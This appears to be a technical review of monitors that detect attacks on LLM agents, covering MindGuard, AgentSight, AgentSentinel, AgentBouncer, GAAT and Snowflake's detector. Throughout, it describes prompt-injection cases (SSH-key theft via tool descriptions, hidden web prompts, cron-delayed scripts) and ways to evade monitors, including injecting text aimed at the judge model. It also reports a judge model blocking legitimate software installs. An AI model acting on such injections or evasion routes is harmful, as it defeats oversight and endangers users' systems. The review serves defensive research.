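With a random split, metadata would have seemed nearly as useful as content. Its apparent success came largely from tool names, which identify the task. The same problem affects content to a lesser degree, and a score of 0.992 would have suggested an almost perfect detector.

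Zavrak also merged the two collections, added 832 harmless sessions from a different agent framework and got an AUROC of 0.986 with XGBoost on a random split. A classifier could recognise some harmless sessions by their framework. This result is weak evidence of how well it would perform in a new company.

TraceAegis learns an agent's routine from past runs and checks new runs of the same agent against it, so its training and test runs are similar by design. This is a fair test if the operator will use the detector only on that agent. But the scores don't predict how well it would work on a different agent without training on that agent's past runs.

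### Attacks that change one argument

GraphSAGE's recall varied greatly with what the attacker had altered. In one test run on RAS-Eval, it caught 87% of the 527 attacks that changed both arguments and results, 82% of the 77 that changed only results, and 37% (21) of the 57 that changed only arguments. With so few argument-only cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 37% figure runs from about 26% to 50%. Zavrak gives no such breakdown for XGBoost, which may have done better.

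Zavrak explains that a different file path or document number barely changes an embedding. Even an embedding that captured the change would not be enough, because the detector does not receive the user's request. If the user asks for paper 418 and the agent downloads paper 481, the call on its own is as plausible as the correct one. A detector would have to compare the argument with the request, or with a rule about where the argument may come from, as FIDES does with its provenance labels.

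A recipient's address is also a single argument. In the Berlin example from the beginning, the attacker redirects the confirmation email by changing one address, though he also adds an attachment. Some of the most harmful attacks may therefore be the kind that GraphSAGE caught least often.

### One attack in 10,000 sessions

On RAS-Eval, XGBoost caught 92.7% of the attacks and flagged 7.1% of the harmless sessions. If one session in 10,000 were an attack, the precision formula would give

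precision = (0.0001 × 0.927) / (0.0001 × 0.927 + 0.9999 × 0.071) ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. A million sessions would include 100 attacks. XGBoost would flag 93 of them and about 71,000 harmless sessions, roughly 766 false alarms for each real one. At five minutes per alarm, analysts would need nearly 6,000 hours to review them all. TraceAegis's rates on the clinic runs would give a precision of about 0.3%.

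This doesn't show up in the benchmark results because 86% of the benchmark's sessions are attacks. With that mix, the same recall and false-positive rate give XGBoost a precision of about 99%. A detector that flagged every session would have a precision of 86% and an F1 of 0.93, close to the 0.958 that Zavrak reports for XGBoost.

If one session in 10,000 is an attack, XGBoost would have to keep its recall and flag at most one in about 11,000 harmless sessions for half of its alarms to be real. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take more than 30,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm. RAS-Eval has 605, and any one test uses only some of them, so even a perfect result on it could not show that the detector was ready for a busy system.

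An operator could raise the threshold and review only the highest-scoring sessions. Whether that would help depends on how many harmless sessions score as high as the attacks, which cannot be determined from AUROC. Operators also need labelled attacks to train the classifier. In a separate test on RAS-Eval, another graph network's AUROC was 0.94 with all the labels but 0.80 with 10% of them. Training it first on harmless sessions, which companies have plenty of, did not help.

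A lopsided mix of training examples can also affect what a detector learns. Del Rosario (2026), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on 80,851 examples, about 90% of them focused on attacks. The model reads traces in OpenTelemetry's format and labels each one benign, suspicious or malicious. Zavrak's overview incorrectly lists this detector as XGBoost or random forest.

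Del Rosario tested it on 15 malicious and 15 harmless traces. It labelled 9 of the malicious traces and 10 of the harmless ones malicious. Those 10 false alarms give the 66.7% false-positive rate that Zavrak quotes. It labelled the remaining 11 traces suspicious, so a team that investigated both labels would have to look at every trace.

When a workflow queried a database, created a PDF and emailed the report, the model classified it as data theft. It classified a routine check of disk space as an attempt to exhaust resources. Yet it rated another trace as only suspicious, even though that trace showed a read of a system's password file and a transfer of data to an attacker's server. Del Rosario concludes that the model had learned to associate any multi-step sequence with an attack. A longer prompt that explained, with examples, that most business workflows are harmless did not change the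 results.

Fifteen harmless traces are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 85%. The model had answered 74% of 70 multiple-choice security questions correctly, so its knowledge of security was a poor predictor of how well it would judge traces. Del Rosario proposes retraining on equal numbers of harmless and malicious traces, but has not yet tested this.

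### Judging a call before it runs

Zavrak's detector needs the complete set of calls, so it works only after a session has ended. This suits investigations and audits. Zavrak notes that a live version would have to update its graph after each call and would need a policy for making decisions from partial evidence.

Liu and colleagues also judged complete runs, but a gateway could probably apply their order check during a run. Once the agent calls orthopaedics before A1, no later call can make the order normal, so the gateway could hold the call. The check for meaning is slower because it needs a language model to compare conditions.

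*MindGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call after the model has written it and before any software executes it. It targets attacks in which a tool's description contains hostile instructions. For example, a description might tell the agent to read the user's SSH key, a file used to log in to other computers, before creating any directory. When the user asks for a new directory, the agent reads the key with an ordinary file tool, and the tool with the hostile description never runs.

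MindGuard looks for the description's influence in the model's attention weights. For each possible source, such as the user's request or a tool's description, it takes the attention that the tokens of the call pay to the tokens of that source, squares each weight and adds them up. Squaring keeps thousands of tiny weights from adding up to a large total. MindGuard first removes tokens that attract attention everywhere regardless of their meaning. It then computes a ratio for each tool that the agent did not call:

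ratio = w(uncalled tool) / (w(user's request) + w(called tool))

Here w is the total for each source. In a normal call, the weights might be 0.1 for an uncalled tool, 0.5 for the request and 0.4 for the called tool, which gives a ratio of 0.11. If a hostile description drove the call, they might be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, for a ratio of 1.2. MindGuard raises an alarm when the ratio exceeds a threshold and treats the uncalled tool with the high ratio as the suspected source. It computes the ratio separately for the tool's name and for the arguments, so it can also respond when a description changes only an email's recipient.

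The results for one small model, Qwen3-8B, show how the threshold affects errors.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate, hostile description present but without effect | False-positive rate, no hostile description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 13.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 94.1% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 91.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

The check took less than a second and needed no extra model call. Across seven model configurations, its average precision (a summary of precision over all levels of recall) was 94–99% when the harmless cases contained no hostile descriptions. When it caught an attack, it identified the right tool at least 95% of the time.

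The false-positive rate of 0.0% comes from 479 harmless cases, so the true rate could be around 0.6%. If one in 10,000 calls were an attack, a false-positive rate of 0.6% would mean a precision of only 1.4%. The recall of 91.2% comes from 68 attacks. Wang and colleagues did not test attackers who wrote descriptions to attract little attention. They argue that such a description could hardly control the model, but acknowledge that this argument is not proof.

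MindGuard needs the model's attention weights, so Wang and colleagues intend it mainly for model providers. They argue that records of an agent's behaviour cannot reveal this kind of attack. That seems too strong for an agent with a fixed routine, because reading an SSH key would break the usual order of calls. The argument is more convincing when an attack changes a recipient, since the order stays the same. *ChainWatch* points out that the published tests of MindGuard include no multi-step attacks.

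### Scoring each step as it happens

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built a monitor that needs neither the model's internals nor labelled attacks. It learns from healthy runs to predict an agent's next step, using features such as the step's text, the tool it called and any error. During a new run, it measures how far each step differs from the prediction and adds up these surprises:

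Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ)

Here zₜ is the surprise at step t relative to healthy runs, and κ is a small allowance subtracted at each step. With κ = 0.5, a single surprise of 1.5 raises S from 0 to 1, and S falls back if the next steps are normal. Three such surprises in a row raise S to 3, so with a threshold of 2.5, the third triggers the alarm. Scoring a step takes about 0.2 milliseconds, and preparing its features takes about 0.7.

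Dubey studied mainly malfunctions, such as agents that repeat themselves or lose track of their goal, but also ran the monitor on 604 of the longer ATBench sessions. The monitor's AUROC was 0.779, about the same as Zavrak's best result on the whole collection, although the two tests used different sessions. It caught 31% of the unsafe runs overall, 51% of those in which the agent exceeded its authority, and 4% of those that involved inaccurate information.

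The monitor needs several unusual steps to build up evidence. In a different collection of failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the first error, and the monitor caught only 5% of the failures. An attack that reads a file and emails it takes two calls, so the email would probably be sent before the monitor had enough evidence to detect the attack.

The monitor also has to be trained separately for each deployment and retrained when the agents' model changes. When Dubey trained it on agents running one model and tested it on agents running another, with the same tasks and tools, its AUROC fell to 0.527, barely better than chance, and it flagged 75% of the healthy runs. Retraining on healthy runs of the new model raised the AUROC to 0.885.

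Dubey got far fewer false alarms from a fixed rule that checks whether each tool result has a form the tool can return. The rule flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the runs in which Dubey had corrupted the content the agent received, almost always within one step. An attacker who controls the tool could evade the rule by returning a false result in the correct form.

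## AgentSight and AgentSentinel: comparing the agent's words with the computer's actions

A well-formed tool result can hide what the tool did. In the invented Claude Code session, the application recorded one successful `Bash` call for `npx login-fix`. That record would look the same if the program had started ten more processes, including one that read the developer's SSH key and another that connected to an unknown server. The operating system can record each of these steps, but not the request to fix a login bug. Without that request, an analyst can't tell that reading the key was out of place.

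A monitor with both records can compare the agent's task with the computer's actions. Two systems from 2025 do this. AgentSight joins the records and examines them afterward, while AgentSentinel tries to pause sensitive operations until it has judged them.

### Two records from one computer

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source monitor that works without any changes to the agent. It relies on eBPF, a feature of the Linux kernel, which is the core of the operating system. A program must make a system call to the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to another machine. With eBPF, an administrator can load small programs into the running kernel and attach them to chosen points, such as the system call that opens files. Whenever a process reaches that point, the kernel runs the attached program, which can record the process, the file name and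 the time. Before loading a program, the kernel checks that it will finish and access only permitted memory, so operators can use eBPF on production machines.

AgentSight collects the agent's words by reading the messages between the agent and the model, which travel over an encrypted connection. The agent's computer encrypts outgoing text and decrypts incoming text with a shared library such as OpenSSL. AgentSight attaches probes to two of the library's functions, `SSL_write`, which receives text before encrypting it, and `SSL_read`, which returns text after decrypting it. The probes copy the unencrypted text, so AgentSight needs neither the encryption keys nor a proxy between the agent and the model.

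Other probes record new processes, opened files and network connections. A computer produces far too many of these events to analyse, so AgentSight tracks the processes the agent started and those that they started in turn. A filter inside the kernel discards events from every other process.

### Linking a reply to its effects

AgentSight uses three signals to connect a reply from the model to the events it caused:

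- **Process ancestry:** the process that acted is a descendant of the agent.
- **Closeness in time:** the event followed the reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching arguments:** a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

In the `login-fix` case, the model's reply contains the command, and a moment later the agent starts a shell with the same words in its arguments. The timing and the matching text both link the shell to the reply. The program might read the SSH key several seconds later, and the key's file name does not appear in the reply, so only process ancestry connects the read to the agent.

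AgentSight then formats the joined events as a log and gives them to a second language model, which is instructed to act as a security analyst. The second model returns a written explanation and a confidence score. It can detect an action that doesn't fit the task even if no rule forbids it. This analysis runs asynchronously, so AgentSight reports on actions after they have happened.

### One injection test

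Zheng and colleagues told a programming agent to download and build a C project. The project's README sent the agent to a web page containing a hidden prompt, which presented a malicious command as a necessary build step. The agent followed the prompt, read `/etc/passwd`, which lists the computer's user accounts, and sent the contents to an outside server.

AgentSight recorded the whole sequence, from loading the web page to sending the file. It merged 521 raw events into 37, and the second model gave the record a high attack score because the actions did not fit the goal of building the project.

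This single detected attack shows that AgentSight can catch one, but it doesn't establish a detection rate. AgentSight also reports no harmless sessions on which to count false alarms. Harmless builds also download files and run unfamiliar commands, so testing a few hundred of them would reveal more about AgentSight's practical value than testing more attacks.

The team measured the slowdown more systematically, running Claude Code three times on each of three tasks with and without AgentSight.

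| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The mean is 2.9%. These figures measure how much longer the agent's work took, so they presumably leave out the time and cost of the second model's analysis.

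### Actions that outlive the agent

An attacker can keep AgentSight from linking a harmful action to the agent by delaying the action. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a malicious script, adds it to the computer's hourly jobs, and exits. An hour later, cron, the Linux scheduler, runs the script, which gives an attacker remote control of the computer. AgentSight can't link the script to the agent because the script's process descends from cron and starts long after the half-second window has passed.

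AgentLoupe, which Bao and colleagues presented at a workshop that ended on 2 October 2026, labels the processes, files and network connections an agent touches. It also uses eBPF to read the decrypted model traffic, and gives each new prompt an identifier. The process that sent the prompt carries this identifier as a label and passes it to its child processes. When a labelled process writes a file, AgentLoupe stores the label with the file, and any process that later opens or runs the file inherits it. Labels also pass through network connections. In the example, the label passes from the prompt to the agent, the script, the scheduler's shell and the attacker's connection.

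Such labels can spread until almost everything on the computer carries one, as FIDES's labels do in a model's input. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label for each independent prompt and recording a link to the old one. Operators can also set labels to expire, although an attacker could then schedule the job to run after they expire.

The team tested AgentLoupe on the scheduled script and on a second attack, in which an agent wrote a harmful instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, and an agent in a later session obeyed it. AgentLoupe traced each attack back to the model exchange that began it, and its analysing model reported the attacks with confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.90. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would have missed both links, but they leave a direct comparison on such attacks to future work. They also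 have not measured how often AgentLoupe attaches a label wrongly or loses one.

Following the labels makes AgentLoupe slower. On three similar programming tasks, it added 4.5%, 8.0% and 7.7% to the completion time. AgentSight added 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% on the same machine, again averaging 2.9%.

### Holding an operation for a verdict

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSentinel*, wanted to stop attacks as well as explain them. Their system protects computer-use agents, which operate a whole computer through its shell, screen, mouse and keyboard. It places 16 probes in the operating system to watch processes, files and network connections. When a sensitive operation occurs, AgentSentinel suspends the responsible process and evaluates the operation in up to three steps:

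1. It applies fixed rules, such as one that forbids a program to kill the monitor.
2. If no rule decides the case, it checks whether it has already approved the same operation for this task or for all tasks.
3. Otherwise, it asks a language model. The model receives a summary of the agent's task, the operation, and the chain of processes that led to it.

If the verdict is "safe", the process continues. Otherwise, AgentSentinel kills the process and adds a security alert to the error message the agent receives, so the agent can look for another way to do the job.

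One of the team's cases shows why the chain of processes helps. A user asks the agent to view a temporary file with an unfamiliar tool called `task`, and the agent runs `task head -n 1 /tmp/test1`. `task` is a script that executes each of its arguments, so it would try to run `/tmp/test1` as a program. A monitor that read only the command would have no grounds to flag it, because it looks like a request for the file's first line. AgentSentinel detected the attempt to execute the file.

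### Results on 60 attacks

Hu and colleagues built BadComputerUse, a benchmark of 60 attack scenarios. Some add a malicious command to the user's request, while others put hostile text in a web page or replace a standard program such as `ls` with a backdoored version. Without a defence, 87% of the attacks succeeded on average against agents running on four models. The next table shows the percentage of scenarios with each outcome when AgentSentinel was active. In each row, the same model ran the agent and judged its operations.

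| Model | Successful defence | False stop | Missed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.7 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 61.7 | 23.3 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.7 | 18.3 | 5.0 |
| Average | 79.6 | 10.8 | 4.2 |

In the remaining scenarios, the agent failed at the task or the attack did not work for other reasons. The paper's list of definitions swaps the last two columns, but its discussion of individual cases supports the order used here. A weak defence that only put marks around the user's request scored 0% and 81.2% in these columns, which also supports this order because it makes sense only if the second number is the share of missed attacks.

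The defence depended mostly on the system records. When the team removed them and gave the same judging models only the task and the tool calls, the average rate of successful defence fell from 79.6% to 29.2%.

Most false stops involved `apt`, the command that installs software on many Linux systems. In one scenario, the agent needed a program to extract text from a PDF. GPT-4o refused the installation because it would modify the system, then refused an attempt to build the program from source for the same reason, and the agent gave up. The 10.8% understates how often AgentSentinel interfered with harmless work, because the team counted a scenario as a successful defence if the agent recovered from a false stop and finished its task. Every scenario also contained an attack, so the figure is not a false-positive rate for ordinary sessions.

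Both Claude models missed an attack because AgentSentinel was set to hold operations only down to the fourth level of processes, counting the agent as the first, and the harmful process was on the fifth. The system still logged the event, so a later review could have found it.

Hu and colleagues report the delay only as the number of questions sent to the judging model, because they considered timings in seconds too unreliable when network delays varied. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 60 tasks produced 4,990 held operations. Fixed rules decided 56% of them, earlier approvals decided 14%, and the model decided the other 30%, which came to about 2.8 questions per tool call.

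### Harm within a single system call

In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) measured the delay by running AgentSentinel with a programming agent on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. On harmless tasks, AgentSentinel queried the judging model an average of 63.7 times per task and increased completion time by 356%, adding about three and a half minutes to a task that normally took one.

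They then tried 340 attacks, combining each of 85 harmful goals with four delivery methods: an instruction added to the task, a tool that secretly does harm, a malicious script already on the computer, and a code repository whose tests carry out the attack. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of tool calls that each monitor caused to fail when there was no attack.

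| Monitor | Records it examines | Malicious tool | Repository tests | All attacks | Failed harmless calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | none |
| Drift | task, tool calls and results | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | task and tool calls | 12.9 | 17.6 | 11.5 | 71.6 |
| AgentSentinel | task and system events | 50.6 | 42.4 | 33.8 | 2.5 |
| AgentBouncer | task, tool call and system calls | 7.1 | 7.1 | 10.6 | 0.25 |

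Drift, which checks whether each tool call fits a plan, missed every attack that a malicious tool or a repository's tests carried out, because the calls themselves looked like normal work. Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, stopped most attacks only because it refused most tool calls, including harmless ones, so the agent solved just 1% of the harmless tasks. AgentSentinel and AgentBouncer did much better because they could examine what the tools did.

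AgentSentinel often intervened too late. In 24 attacks, it killed the process after all the damage was done, and in 37 more, after some of it was done. For example, a tool called `validate_patch` checked the agent's code as advertised but also deleted a file containing the computer's group passwords. AgentSentinel correctly flagged the deletion as harmful and killed the tool, but the file was already gone. An attacker could divide a larger attack into several such steps, each completed by a single system call.

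This contradicts Hu and colleagues, who say the system suspends a sensitive operation until there is a verdict. One possible explanation is that a process that receives a stop signal during a system call may finish that call before it stops. The deleted files are hard to dispute, even though Joos and Pradel had an interest in the outcome because AgentBouncer is their own system and they designed the attacks.

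AgentBouncer avoids the problem by using seccomp, a kernel feature that passes selected system calls to the monitor before they run. If the monitor denies a call, the kernel never runs it, and the tool receives an ordinary permission error. A language model assesses how safe the operation is and how necessary it is for the task. It refuses anything unsafe, and requires more certainty about safety when the operation seems less necessary.

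This model takes about 3.3 seconds to judge an operation, and an average task produced 28,167 operations. Joos and Pradel estimate that having it judge every operation would have taken 25.5 hours. Instead, AgentBouncer used 60 fixed rules to allow 96.7% of the operations, such as reading shared libraries, and reused stored verdicts for nearly all the others. The model judged only about eight operations per task. AgentBouncer still increased the completion time by 79%, from 60 to 108 seconds.

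These shortcuts can let attacks through. In one run, the model allowed a harmless read in a system directory and extended its approval to the whole directory, so a malicious tool could later read another file there without a check. A different weakness is AgentSentinel's limit of 110 seconds of checks per process, which it needs because the agent would otherwise abandon the tool call. After that, AgentSentinel only logs the process's operations. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a tool call with many sensitive operations could exceed the limit, and malicious operations might then go unchecked.

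A monitor that checks every operation in time may still have too little information to judge it. AgentSentinel gave its judge a record that a program had connected to a server, but not the web address or the data the program sent. The judge approved the connection in 32 of 100 network attacks, compared with 2 for AgentBouncer, which decrypts web traffic through a proxy. An operation may also cause no harm until later, like the entry in the hourly schedule. Joos and Pradel mention code that a different system runs after the agent has finished, when AgentBouncer is no longer active.

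### Warn, restrict, halt

AgentSentinel can only let a process continue or kill it, so every false stop makes at least part of a tool call fail. It made 36 false stops in 85 harmless tasks that Joos and Pradel ran, 29 of them because it judged operations against an outdated record of the current tool call. The agent usually tried again and finished its work. AgentBouncer interfered with slightly more of the harmless calls, 3.4% against 2.5%, but it denied only individual operations, and most programs kept working. For example, `ls` looks up user names in `/etc/passwd` and prints numeric IDs if it cannot open the file.

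A monitor can further reduce the damage from its mistakes by matching its response to the evidence. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) proposes a design called GAAT that does this. GAAT adds fields to OpenTelemetry spans for the data's sensitivity, the country whose rules apply and the agents that have handled the data. It checks each span against 25 fixed rules and chooses one of five responses.

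| Level | Response | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Allow | none |
| 1 | Alert | warns the operator |
| 2 | Flag | marks the case for attention |
| 3 | Redirect | diverts the operation |
| 4 | Quarantine | withdraws the agent's tool access and cuts it off from the network and other agents |

The level depends on the type of violation and on the agent's recent history:

level = min(4, b + ⌊h / k⌋)

Here b is the starting level for the type of violation, h is the number of violations the agent has committed within a set period, and k is the number of violations that raises the response by one level. The brackets mean rounding down. With b = 1 and k = 2, GAAT sends alerts at first, flags the agent after two violations, diverts its operations after four and quarantines it after six. If an agent commits more than 3k violations within a quarter of the period, GAAT quarantines it immediately, and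 only a person can release it.

This kind of escalation suits repeated minor violations. An agent's first recorded violation may be a data theft, so an operator would need to start data theft at level 3 or 4. Alerts also achieve nothing unless somebody acts on them, as the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 showed.

Pathak and Jain tested GAAT on five agents that process orders for an online shop. They inserted 250 violations among 5,000 operations, such as sending European customers' data to the United States or using data without consent. GAAT prevented 98.3% of the violations. A system that checked each agent separately, modelled on NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, prevented 78.8%. It missed cases in which one agent passed European data to a second, which passed it to a third in the United States, because neither step looked wrong by itself.

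None of these violations was a prompt injection, and all followed patterns that the rules covered, so the test is weak evidence of how well GAAT handles attackers who adapt. In a separate comparison, replacing the five levels with a choice between allowing and denying raised the false-positive rate from 1.1% to 8.9%, because GAAT had to deny borderline cases that it would otherwise have flagged. This supports graduated responses, but the paper's false-positive rates vary. The rate was 0.9% in the main test and 0.14% in another with the same share of violations. If one operation in 10,000 were a violation, precision at these rates would be about 1% to 7%. Most interventions would be mistakes, so it would matter a great deal whether they were alerts or quarantines.

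The timing is also unclear. Pathak and Jain count a violation as prevented if GAAT blocked it before the operation was complete. But they measure GAAT's median response time of 127 milliseconds from the end of the span, when the recorded operation would normally be over. They also say a dashboard with no automatic enforcement prevented 27.1% of the violations, which doesn't fit their definition. An operator would have to test whether GAAT can stop a transfer or only respond afterwards.

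### Text an attacker wrote into the records

The records a monitor reads can contain text written by an attacker. File names, command arguments, web addresses and tool results all come partly from outside, and the agent's prompts may include whole web pages. If a language model judges these records, it can mistake this text for instructions, just as the agent can. For instance, an attacker could include a command argument stating that an administrator has already approved the operation.

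*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) therefore recommends fixed checks wherever possible, such as comparing a file's hash with the expected value. Where a check needs a model, the paper suggests that the model extract a few specific facts and a fixed rule make the decision. An attacker might still corrupt a fact but could no longer persuade the model to approve the operation outright.

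Another defence is to remove outside text from the records before the judge reads them. AgentSentinel's probes record that a process opened a file or a connection, but do not forward most of the contents. Its judge also receives command arguments as separate, labelled fields. Hu and colleagues tested the system with five attacks on its own components, each against the same four models, and AgentSentinel stopped 17 of the 20 attempts.

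The two Claude models resisted all five attacks. Hostile text written into a file failed against every model, which is expected if the judge never received it. Hostile text in a command's arguments misled GPT-4-Turbo, and Hu and colleagues suggest masking sensitive parts of the arguments as well. An instruction in the user's task misled GPT-4o, which had to summarise the task for the judge. In the third successful attack, GPT-4-Turbo included details of an old task in its summary of a new one, so the judge accepted operations that had been safe only for the old task. Five attacks are too few to estimate how often sanitising would work against an attacker who could keep trying.

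AgentSight is at more risk here because its second model reads a record built partly from the agent's prompts and replies. In the injection test, the hidden prompt on the web page was addressed to the programming agent. An attacker who knew about the monitor could add instructions addressed to the second model, but none of the AgentSight case studies includes such an attack.

AgentBouncer's judge does not receive tool results or the contents of files that a program writes, so it also misses some evidence of attacks. When attackers added malicious commands to `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands that runs whenever the user opens a shell, the judge was shown only that a program was trying to write to the file. Programs often do this for legitimate reasons, and 5 of the 20 attacks of this type succeeded. Joos and Pradel suggest showing the judge the new content, which would help it recognise the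 malicious commands but would also let the attacker send text to the judge.

GAAT digitally signs every span so that an attacker cannot easily insert a false one, and it detected 98.7% of forged records in the team's tests. But a signature confirms only which component produced a record. If an agent runs a command that contains hostile text, the record of that command is genuine, so its signature is valid.

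## Snowflake's review of 610 flagged sessions

In the studies so far, researchers usually knew which test sessions contained an attack because they had written the attacks themselves. A company using a detector does not know this in advance, so someone has to investigate each flagged session. Snowflake, which sells cloud data storage and analysis, did this with a detector it had run on internal data. It reports that reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions, confirmed 21 and classed 561 as authorised engineering or security work.

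Snowflake published two descriptions of this detector in October 2026 that differ in scope. In the post on the 610 sessions, Snowflake limits the detector to cyber misuse by users, such as an employee who directs an agent to break into a system, and says it is not a general check on agents that exceed or misread a legitimate task. In the other post, Snowflake calls the product Dangerous Agent Activity Detection (DAAD) and includes this kind of overreach, along with biological threats and breaches of company policy. Snowflake doesn't explain the difference, so the results in one post may not hold for the detector described in the other.

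Indirect prompt injection doesn't fit well as either user misuse or agent overreach. When a hostile web page redirects an agent, the user has done nothing wrong. DAAD would probably treat the case as overreach, but Snowflake reports no test with injected instructions.

### From trace to verdict

The detector uses each trace to reconstruct what Snowflake calls a trajectory, the ordered sequence of objectives, decisions and actions. It converts the events to one format because they come from different products.

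Before a model reads a session, software removes secrets such as access keys and replaces identities with aliases that apply only within that session. The model can presumably still link two requests made by the same person, and authorised staff can look up who it was. A final scan searches for sensitive data that the redaction missed. If it finds any, the detector marks the whole session as failed and sends none of it to the model. A session in which someone steals passwords seems especially likely to fail this way, so an operator shouldn't ignore the failures.

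Snowflake's detector therefore records a failure rather than a harmless verdict when a model returns an error or malformed output. It retries what it can and lists the rest as exceptions. If failures counted as harmless, an attacker could escape detection by having a tool return something the detector could not process.

The detector splits sessions that are too long for a model to read at once into overlapping pieces, without cutting any event in two. Snowflake gives no sizes, but suppose each piece holds up to 100 events and shares 20 with the next. A session of 250 events becomes events 1–100, 81–180 and 161–250. If the agent reads a password at event 95 and uses it at event 105, the middle piece contains both events, but no piece would contain both if the agent used the password at event 200. The detector combines the pieces into one result for the session and preserves some surrounding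 context, but a theft could still go unnoticed if every piece looked harmless by itself. Each event keeps its original identifier, so a reviewer can trace a finding back to the evidence.

### Two stages of screening

Running a strong model on every session is too expensive, so DAAD starts with a cheaper one, which clears the sessions it classifies as harmless and passes the rest to the stronger model. The stronger model also receives context, such as the user's role and permissions. Both models return a decision, supporting evidence, a short rationale and a confidence score.

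The error rates of the two stages multiply. Let r₁ be the share of attacks that the first stage passes on, and r₂ the share of those that the second stage flags. Let f₁ and f₂ be the same shares for harmless sessions. For the whole detector,

recall = r₁ × r₂

false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

For example, the first stage might forward 80% of attacks and 5% of harmless sessions, and the second might flag 90% of the attacks and 4% of the harmless sessions it receives. The detector would then have a false-positive rate of 0.2% and a recall of 72%, and the expensive model would read about one session in twenty. Improving the second stage could never raise recall above 80%, because it doesn't receive the attacks that the first stage cleared. An operator should therefore set the first stage to forward many harmless sessions and rely on the second to remove them.

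### What the reviewers found

Snowflake's reviewers examined the original request, the agent's actions, evidence of authorisation and the outcome of each flagged session.

| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

The precision on this set was therefore about 3.4%, or one confirmed case in 29 flagged sessions. If all 28 unresolved sessions were confirmed, it would rise to 8.0%. The confirmed cases include both blocked attempts and actions that took effect. They also include agents that exceeded the user's request, even though Snowflake had designed the detector to catch misuse by users. Snowflake does not say how many of the 21 cases belong to each group, so they should not all be counted as attacks.

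The review cannot show how many dangerous sessions the detector missed, because the reviewers only examined sessions it had flagged. Its recall would be 81% (21 of 26) if it missed 5 dangerous sessions, but about 4% (21 of 521) if it missed 500. The false-positive rate is also unknown, because Snowflake doesn't give the total number of sessions in the data. The 561 false alarms would be about 5.6% of 10,000 harmless sessions, but less than 0.06% of a million. Snowflake says it does not present the findings as production accuracy.

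To estimate recall, reviewers would also have to read a random sample of unflagged sessions, which takes a lot of work when attacks are rare. If they read 300 and found no attacks, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of unflagged sessions were attacks. Among 100,000 unflagged sessions, that could still mean almost 1,000 attacks. It takes less work to plant test attacks in ordinary traffic and count how many the detector flags, but the result depends on how closely the planted attacks resemble real ones.

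### Why debugging looks like an attack

According to Snowflake, most of the flagged activity was legitimate work such as defensive security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks, telemetry analysis and code optimisation. This work is hard to tell from an attack. In a hypothetical case, an engineer asks an agent why a nightly report no longer reaches its database. The agent lists the machines that respond on the network, opens a configuration file that contains a password, checks which accounts can read the database and tries to log in. An intruder who wanted to copy the database might take the same four steps in the same order.

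The evidence that Snowflake's reviewers used could separate the two cases.

| Evidence | Troubleshooting | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | find out why the report fails | get into the payroll database |
| Authorisation | the engineer maintains the report | the user has no role in payroll |
| Outcome | the agent corrects an expired password | the agent sends 40,000 records to an outside server |

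Snowflake concludes that the technique an agent used and the model's confidence were "poor substitutes for context". Raising the confidence threshold would therefore probably not have removed most of the false alarms. Snowflake plans to make authorisation, ownership, the scope of the request and the effect more prominent in the evidence before the detector escalates a case.

Each of these can still mislead. A malicious employee can describe a harmful task in innocent terms or split it across several requests. Authorisation is often recorded outside the trace, in a ticket or a staff directory, and a broad role may permit far more than the task requires. A harmless outcome doesn't prove a session was benign, because another control may have blocked an attack. An inline monitor has no outcome to examine.

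### Trials with security testers and engineers

Snowflake tested the effect of context in a three-week trial on about 6,000 sessions from staff who attack its systems with permission. DAAD initially found potentially risky activity by every participant, but it raised no alerts once it accounted for the authorised scope of their testing.

This trial suggests that knowing who is allowed to do what can remove many false alarms. However, a rule that ignored everything the testers did would also have raised no alerts. To rule this out, Snowflake would need to include sessions in which a tester attacked a system outside the agreed scope, and it reports none. An attacker who took over a tester's account would benefit from such a rule.

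In a separate trial, DAAD analysed about 12,000 trajectories from engineers as a control group and flagged three people. In the one real case, an agent had terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace. In the other two, users were doing development work that resembled network enumeration (listing the machines and services on a network). One in three is a much higher share than 3.4%, but it counts people instead of sessions, and with only three cases its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 79%.

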